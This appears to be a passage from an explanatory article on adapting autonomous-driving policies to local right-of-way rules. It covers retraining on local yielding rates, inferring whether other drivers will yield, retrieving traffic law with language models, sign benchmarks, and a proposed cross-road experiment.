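Adding the right number of violations at random would not make the simulated Belgian junction realistic. If every driver ignored the rule 27% of the time, the total would match the observations, but q, the chance that the other driver yields, would be 0.73 on both roads. Instead, q should be 0.6 for a car with priority on the quiet road and 0.91 for one on the busy road. At 0.73, going is worth about 6.5 points and waiting is worth 6, so a policy that could only go or wait would learn to go on both roads. At the realistic 0.6, it would do better to wait on the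 quiet road.

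## How can a policy be adapted and tested for other rules?

At the Belgian junction without signs, drivers yielded 60% of the time to a car with priority on the quiet road and 91% of the time to one on the busy road. An engineer could program both rates into a simulator and retrain the policy. The software can also adapt while the car is driving, either by predicting whether each driver it meets will yield or by looking up the local traffic code.

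| Remedy | What it requires | What it doesn't provide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retraining with local traffic | Counts of who yields to whom, a map of the signs, another training run | Protection where habits differ from the counts |
| Inferring whether a driver will yield | A few seconds of watching that driver, training among several kinds of driver | Knowledge of who should go first by law |
| Supplying the traffic code | The law in a usable form, a way to recognise which part applies | Knowledge of whether other drivers will obey |

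### Retraining for a new place

Measuring accurately how often drivers follow a rule takes many hours. Thirty hours of observation in Belgium produced only the 115 encounters behind the 60% figure, so by the standard margin-of-error formula the true rate could be about 9 percentage points higher or lower. That is precise enough to distinguish a junction where drivers usually follow the rule from one where they often don't, but a city has many junctions and their rates differ.

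Tram (2024), in *Learning When To Drive in Uncertain Scenarios*, a doctoral thesis from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, describes a way to reuse what a company already knows. He imagines a company that has policies for the United States and Britain and wants to drive in India. The method treats the transition dynamics of the new country as a weighted mixture of known ones:

$$P_{\text{new}} = w_1P_1 + w_2P_2 + \dots + w_mP_m, \qquad w_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

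The program treats a new place as a weighted mixture of places it already knows. It records what follows each of its actions, chooses the weights that make those records most likely, and plans for the resulting mixture. It then drives on and adjusts the weights again. If every driver yields in one known place and 20% do in another, an equal mixture gives a yielding rate of 60%. Mixing these two can't match a place where 10% of drivers yield, because the rate never falls below 20%.

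The mixture also applies again at every step, so it describes drivers who keep changing their minds better than a population in which some always yield and others never do. Tram found that the method learned faster than the alternatives on two simulated control tasks, in which a program steers jointed devices towards a target. He did not test it on driving.

### Working out whether the other driver will yield

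In *Learning to Navigate Intersections with Unsupervised Driver Trait Inference*, Liu, Chang and colleagues (2021) trained a policy to recognise which drivers would let it in. Their simulated traffic drives on the left. The ego vehicle turns right out of the stem of a T-junction, so it must cross the near lane to join the far one.

The other cars have either conservative or aggressive drivers. Conservative drivers aim for 2.4 metres per second, keep 0.5 to 0.7 metres behind the car ahead and yield if the ego vehicle moves in front of them. Aggressive drivers aim for 3 metres per second, keep 0.3 to 0.5 metres behind the car ahead and drive into the ego vehicle. The policy can observe where the cars are, but not which kind of driver each one has.

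The researchers first ran the traffic without the ego vehicle and collected about 696,000 trajectories. Each trajectory lists how far a car had travelled and how far it was from the car ahead. One network, the encoder, then compressed each trajectory into two numbers, and a second network, the decoder, tried to rebuild the trajectory from them. Training minimized:

$$\mathcal{L} = \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\mathcal{N}(\mu,\sigma)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big) + \lVert \mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert_2$$

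The first term, which has a very small weight β, keeps the two numbers near zero. The second is the difference between the original trajectory x and the rebuilt one. Training uses no labels for which drivers are aggressive, but because the same two numbers must describe the whole trajectory, the encoder reduces the loss most by storing what stays constant about a driver, such as a habit of following closely.

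As a check, Liu and colleagues trained a simple classifier to identify the driver from the two numbers alone. It was right 98.08% of the time, compared with 60.22% when it used the numbers from an earlier method, whose decoder considered only the current moment.

Finally, they froze the encoder and trained the driving policy by reinforcement learning. At regular intervals, the encoder turned the recent movements of each approaching car into two numbers, which the policy received along with the cars' positions. The policy gained 2.5 points for completing the turn and lost 2 for a collision, with small adjustments for speed and time. The researchers repeated this with three shares of conservative drivers and tested each policy in 500 new scenes. On average, the success rate was 2 percentage points below that of a policy that was given every driver's true type.

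Another method in the comparison trained its policy with the true types and then switched to a classifier that was 96% accurate. Its success rate fell considerably because the policy had never learned to handle wrong labels. Liu's policy trained with the encoder's imperfect output from the start.

The invented ten-step junction shows how accurate such an inference needs to be. Suppose half the drivers yield and the policy identifies each driver correctly with probability r before it has to slow down. It goes if it expects the other car to yield and waits otherwise, which earns on average:

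$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[10r + 6(1-r)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[6r - 3(1-r)\big] = 1.5 + 6.5r$$

At 98% accuracy this is about 7.9 points, compared with 7.5 for slowing down to look. Below about 92%, looking is better, and below 69% the policy would do better to wait for everybody.

Accuracy on real roads could be much lower, because the simulator links a driver's following distance and speed to willingness to yield. A real driver may follow closely and still stop for a car with priority. In Belgium, yielding also depended on the road and on who arrived first, neither of which is a trait of the driver.

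Recognising a yielding driver also doesn't teach the policy the law. In one example, Liu's ego vehicle waits for a conservative driver and then cuts in front. If the two reached the junction at the same time, California's rule for T-junctions would require the ego vehicle to yield. Inferring which drivers will yield makes the policy better at finding people who will let it break such a rule.

In his thesis, Tram estimates a driver's intention in the current encounter instead of a lasting trait. His program keeps many guesses, called particles, about each approaching car, and each particle includes an intention either to yield or to go first. As the car moves, the program gives more weight to the particles that predicted its movement well. The total weight of the "yield" particles is the estimated probability that the driver will yield.

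In one version, the policy treats a driver as yielding only if this probability exceeds a threshold. When Tram raised the threshold from 0.5 towards 0.99, collisions fell, but crossings took longer and the car more often stopped safely without crossing. An engineer can therefore change the threshold to adjust how aggressive the policy is without retraining it. In a second version, the policy receives the probability itself as an input throughout training.

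Tram tested both versions and a policy that knew the true intentions. The tests used familiar traffic and traffic where cars could overtake a yielding car, which never happened in training.

| What the policy receives | Collisions, familiar traffic | Collisions, with overtaking | Deadlocks, familiar traffic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True intentions | 1.05% | 10.05% | 0% |
| "Yields" or "goes", by threshold | 1.35% | 4.60% | 0.50% |
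| Estimated probability | 3.70% | 2.53% | 0.30% |

The policy with perfect information had the fewest collisions in familiar traffic and the most in unfamiliar traffic. Tram thinks that training with uncertain estimates made the third policy approach more cautiously. A policy has no need to learn caution when it trains with perfect information or in traffic that always obeys the rules.

Inferring a driver's intention also takes time. In Tram's example, a car approaching at 12 metres per second begins to brake. The driver may intend to stop, or may be slowing as a precaution and speed up again two seconds later. It is certain that the car will stop only after three seconds, and an ego vehicle at the same speed would by then have travelled 36 metres.

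A policy could at least recognise an unfamiliar situation. Another method in the thesis trains several networks on different samples of experience and measures how much their action values disagree. If they disagree too much about every action, the car brakes. This eliminated collisions in test drives that resembled the training and prevented some when other cars drove at unfamiliar speeds. It may not help with a driver who ignores priority, since that car's position and speed can look normal until the driver fails to brake.

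Later researchers have kept both ideas. *Deep Fictitious Play-Based Potential Differential Games for Learning Human-Like Interaction* (2025) models a junction without signals as a game and represents each driver's style as a weight in that game. *Goal-conditioned Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Sample-efficient and Safe Autonomous Driving at Intersections* (2025) lists Liu's method alongside a newer one in which the policy learns to infer drivers' internal states and predict their paths while it learns to drive.

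### Giving the planner the local rules

Traffic codes are already written down, so a planner, the software that chooses the car's path, could consult them without retraining. *Driving Everywhere with Large Language Model Policy Adaptation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes LLaDA, a system that does this. The language model GPT-4 picks one or two keywords based on the planned manoeuvre and a description of the scene. LLaDA finds the paragraphs of the local driver's handbook that contain those keywords, and GPT-4 uses them to revise the plan. For example, if a plan based on California's rules is to turn right at a red light in New York City, LLaDA changes it to waiting.

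The researchers tested LLaDA in Boston, where traffic keeps right, with a planner trained on recordings from Singapore, where traffic keeps left. The handbook made almost no difference. With it, the planned path was on average 0.62 metres from the human driver's instead of 0.63, and the collision rate was 0.56% instead of 0.58%. The test compared three-second plans with recordings, so other road users could not react to the car, and it did not measure whether the car followed right-of-way rules. The language model was also too slow to use while driving.

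Keyword searches can return the wrong provision. To address this, Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, divided Chinese traffic law into 310 provisions and trained a language model to match each one to the situations it covers. On a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missing and irrelevant matches, their method scored 0.80 and the best alternative scored 0.51. The method then derived requirements for the car. In word overlap with an expert's version, these scored 0.73 for things a driver must do and 0.77 for things a driver must not do. A car that relied on them would still miss some duties or get them wrong.

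Engineers can also use the rule to limit which manoeuvres the planner can choose. The survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) describes a planner that retrieves the relevant traffic rules and removes any manoeuvre that would break them.

In *TrafficSignBench*, Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues (2026) measured how much such constraints help. They programmed the rules for 34 Russian traffic signs into a simulator and built situations in which the car has to obey one of the signs. In the yielding tests, a convoy waits on the main road and sets off just as the car approaches. The car passes only if it obeys the sign and reaches its destination.

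| Planner | Success in priority tests | Success with the rule imposed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PPO (reinforcement learning) | 3.0% | 77.3% |
| CaRL (reinforcement learning) | 2.0% | 80.6% |
| PlanT-2 (imitates an expert) | 5.8% | 82.6% |

In the last column, a program restricts the planner's actions near the sign without changing the network, for instance by braking hard before a stop line. CaRL reached its destination in 74% of all the benchmark's tests without this help, so getting lost or stuck can't fully explain its 2% in the priority tests.

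After the researchers also trained PlanT-2 further on successful drives and let it observe the signs, its success rate in the priority tests rose to 57.2%. When they hid each sign's meaning, it obeyed the priority signs in only 18.5% of 120 scenes, down from 71.4%. Unlike the self-play policy in Tartu, this network has learned to act on the signs it observes.

Most of the 34 signs have an equivalent in other countries, from 84% in France to 100% in Turkey, so the benchmark could be used elsewhere with small changes. However, it covers only rules shown on signs, so it doesn't test whether a planner gives way to the right at a junction without them. The planners also receive the signs as data, so they don't have to recognise them in camera images.

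### What companies and regulators have shown

Commercial systems may combine learned networks with maps, hand-written rules and recorded human driving, so their mistakes abroad are not direct evidence about reinforcement learning.

Tesla's driver-assistance system, FSD Supervised, reached Europe in 2026. According to the trade newsletter EVWire, it launched in the Netherlands on 10 April under an exemption from the normal EU rules, and Lithuania, Estonia, Denmark and Belgium had accepted the Dutch certificate by 10 June. ETSC, a European road-safety organisation, expects member states to vote on EU-wide approval, possibly on 15 December (*Q&A*, 2026).

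In its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, the Dutch vehicle authority RDW says it used data from 1.8 million kilometres of European driving and more than 1,000 test runs of its own in reaching its decision. It also stresses that the car is not self-driving and that the driver remains responsible. The legal duty to give way therefore stays with the driver, even if the software controls when the car goes.

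The safety organisation Johanna.be tested FSD on Belgian roads, as Landymore (2026) reports in *Study Finds that FSD Drives like a Homicidal Maniac Around Cyclists*. The system displayed the wrong limit in 90% of the 30 km/h zones. It also failed to show the correct limit on any of six cycle streets, where it repeatedly tried to overtake cyclists, which is illegal there. Yet it often yielded to pedestrians and cyclists without being forced to, so a system can evidently yield often in a new country while still getting local rules wrong. The test did not cover priority between cars at junctions, so it does not show how the system handles priority to the right.

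Uber offers rides in London in cars with software from the British company Wayve. A human still sits behind the wheel because the cars have ordinary private-hire licences, according to *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026). Britain opened a permit route for driverless taxis in May, but the service did not use it. On 27 June, a Waymo car turning right across oncoming traffic in London collided with a motorbike, according to a blog post on robotaxis and congestion in Britain (O'Malley, 2026). One collision doesn't establish who was at fault or how often such cars misjudge priority. Counts of missed yields in each country would be far more useful.

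UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, requires the system to follow the traffic rules of the country it is driving in. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a self-driving vehicle to be able to travel safely and legally, where "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. An approval authority therefore needs an infraction rate as well as a crash rate.

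American regulators can also act after a car is on the road. NHTSA, the federal road-safety agency, opened an investigation of FSD in October 2025 after reports that it had run red lights and moved into opposing lanes. The agency's request for information defines the alleged defect to include responses to signals, signs or lane markings that may violate traffic laws, so a response can qualify without causing a crash.

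Regulators could also monitor compliance directly. At a Chinese competition, Jian and colleagues installed a monitor in 20 automated driving systems from research institutions. The cars drove on real roads while a computer added virtual traffic. More than half failed to yield properly to road users with priority, such as oncoming cars at junctions without signals. The organisers had designed the 15 situations to provoke violations, so the figure doesn't measure how often the systems would fail in ordinary traffic.

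### A proposed cross-test

Nobody appears to have trained policies on both sides of a priority rule and then tested each on the other side. A researcher could do this in highway-env. The design and numbers here are suggestions.

The ego vehicle drives straight across a junction, and all the other cars drive straight along the crossing road, so swapping the priorities changes only how those cars treat the ego vehicle. This removes a complication of the 2019 experiment. The reward stays the same, with points for speed and a penalty for collisions.

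The researcher trains policies on the major road, on the minor road and on an equal mix of both, with the priority flag either hidden or visible. Using 20 random seeds for each of these six combinations gives 120 policies, all trained in traffic where every car obeys priority. The researcher trains another 40 policies on both roads, half of them with the flag visible, in traffic where 20% of cars ignore priority.

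Every policy then drives on both roads, with 0%, 10%, 20% and 40% of cars ignoring priority. These cars keep going when the ego vehicle has priority and stop for it when it doesn't. With 4,000 training drives per policy and 500 test drives per condition, the experiment takes 1.28 million drives. Leurent and Mercat's comparison of three networks took 1.44 million.

The researcher records four results, separately for each road:

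- **Collisions:** the share of drives that end in a crash.
- **Infractions:** the share in which the ego vehicle enters while a moving car with priority is less than three seconds away.
- **Waiting time:** the seconds the ego vehicle spends below 1 metre per second before it enters.
- **Deadlocks:** the share in which the ego vehicle and another car both stand still for ten seconds, each waiting for the other.

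For the last of these, highway-env needs to be changed so that some of its yielding cars wait until the ego vehicle has crossed. Currently, they drive on as soon as the ego vehicle stops.

The mechanism behind the 2019 result predicts the following in obedient traffic:

| Trained on | Priority flag | On the major road | On the minor road |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Major road | Hidden or visible | Goes first | Goes anyway, with many collisions |
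| Minor road | Hidden or visible | Waits, with delays and deadlocks | Waits |
| Both roads | Hidden | Waits, or slows to look | Waits, or slows to look |
| Both roads | Visible | Goes first | Waits |

A visible flag should make little difference to a policy trained on one road, because the flag never changes there and so gives the policy no useful information.

A policy could match the last row without having learned the rule. Among obedient cars, the flag also predicts who will brake, and the policy may use it only for that. To test whether it does, a researcher can start the policy from identical positions and speeds and vary the flag and the other car's behaviour independently. If the policy's first action changes with the flag, the policy is at least using the flag.

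The decisive test uses traffic in which breaking the rule would be safe. The researcher trains new policies where every car brakes for the ego vehicle on both roads, so the flag no longer predicts braking. If the reward covers only speed and collisions, a policy should go first everywhere. If the reward also penalizes infractions and the policy waits on the minor road, it is waiting because of the rule. It should also wait on the minor road at a junction it never saw in training.

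Going first whenever the other car was going to brake, whatever the flag showed, would count against a policy, as would behaviour that depended only on the road it had trained on. A policy could also pass the test for infractions and still crash often when 40% of cars ignore priority. It would have learned when it has priority, but would still need to learn to check whether the other driver is stopping.
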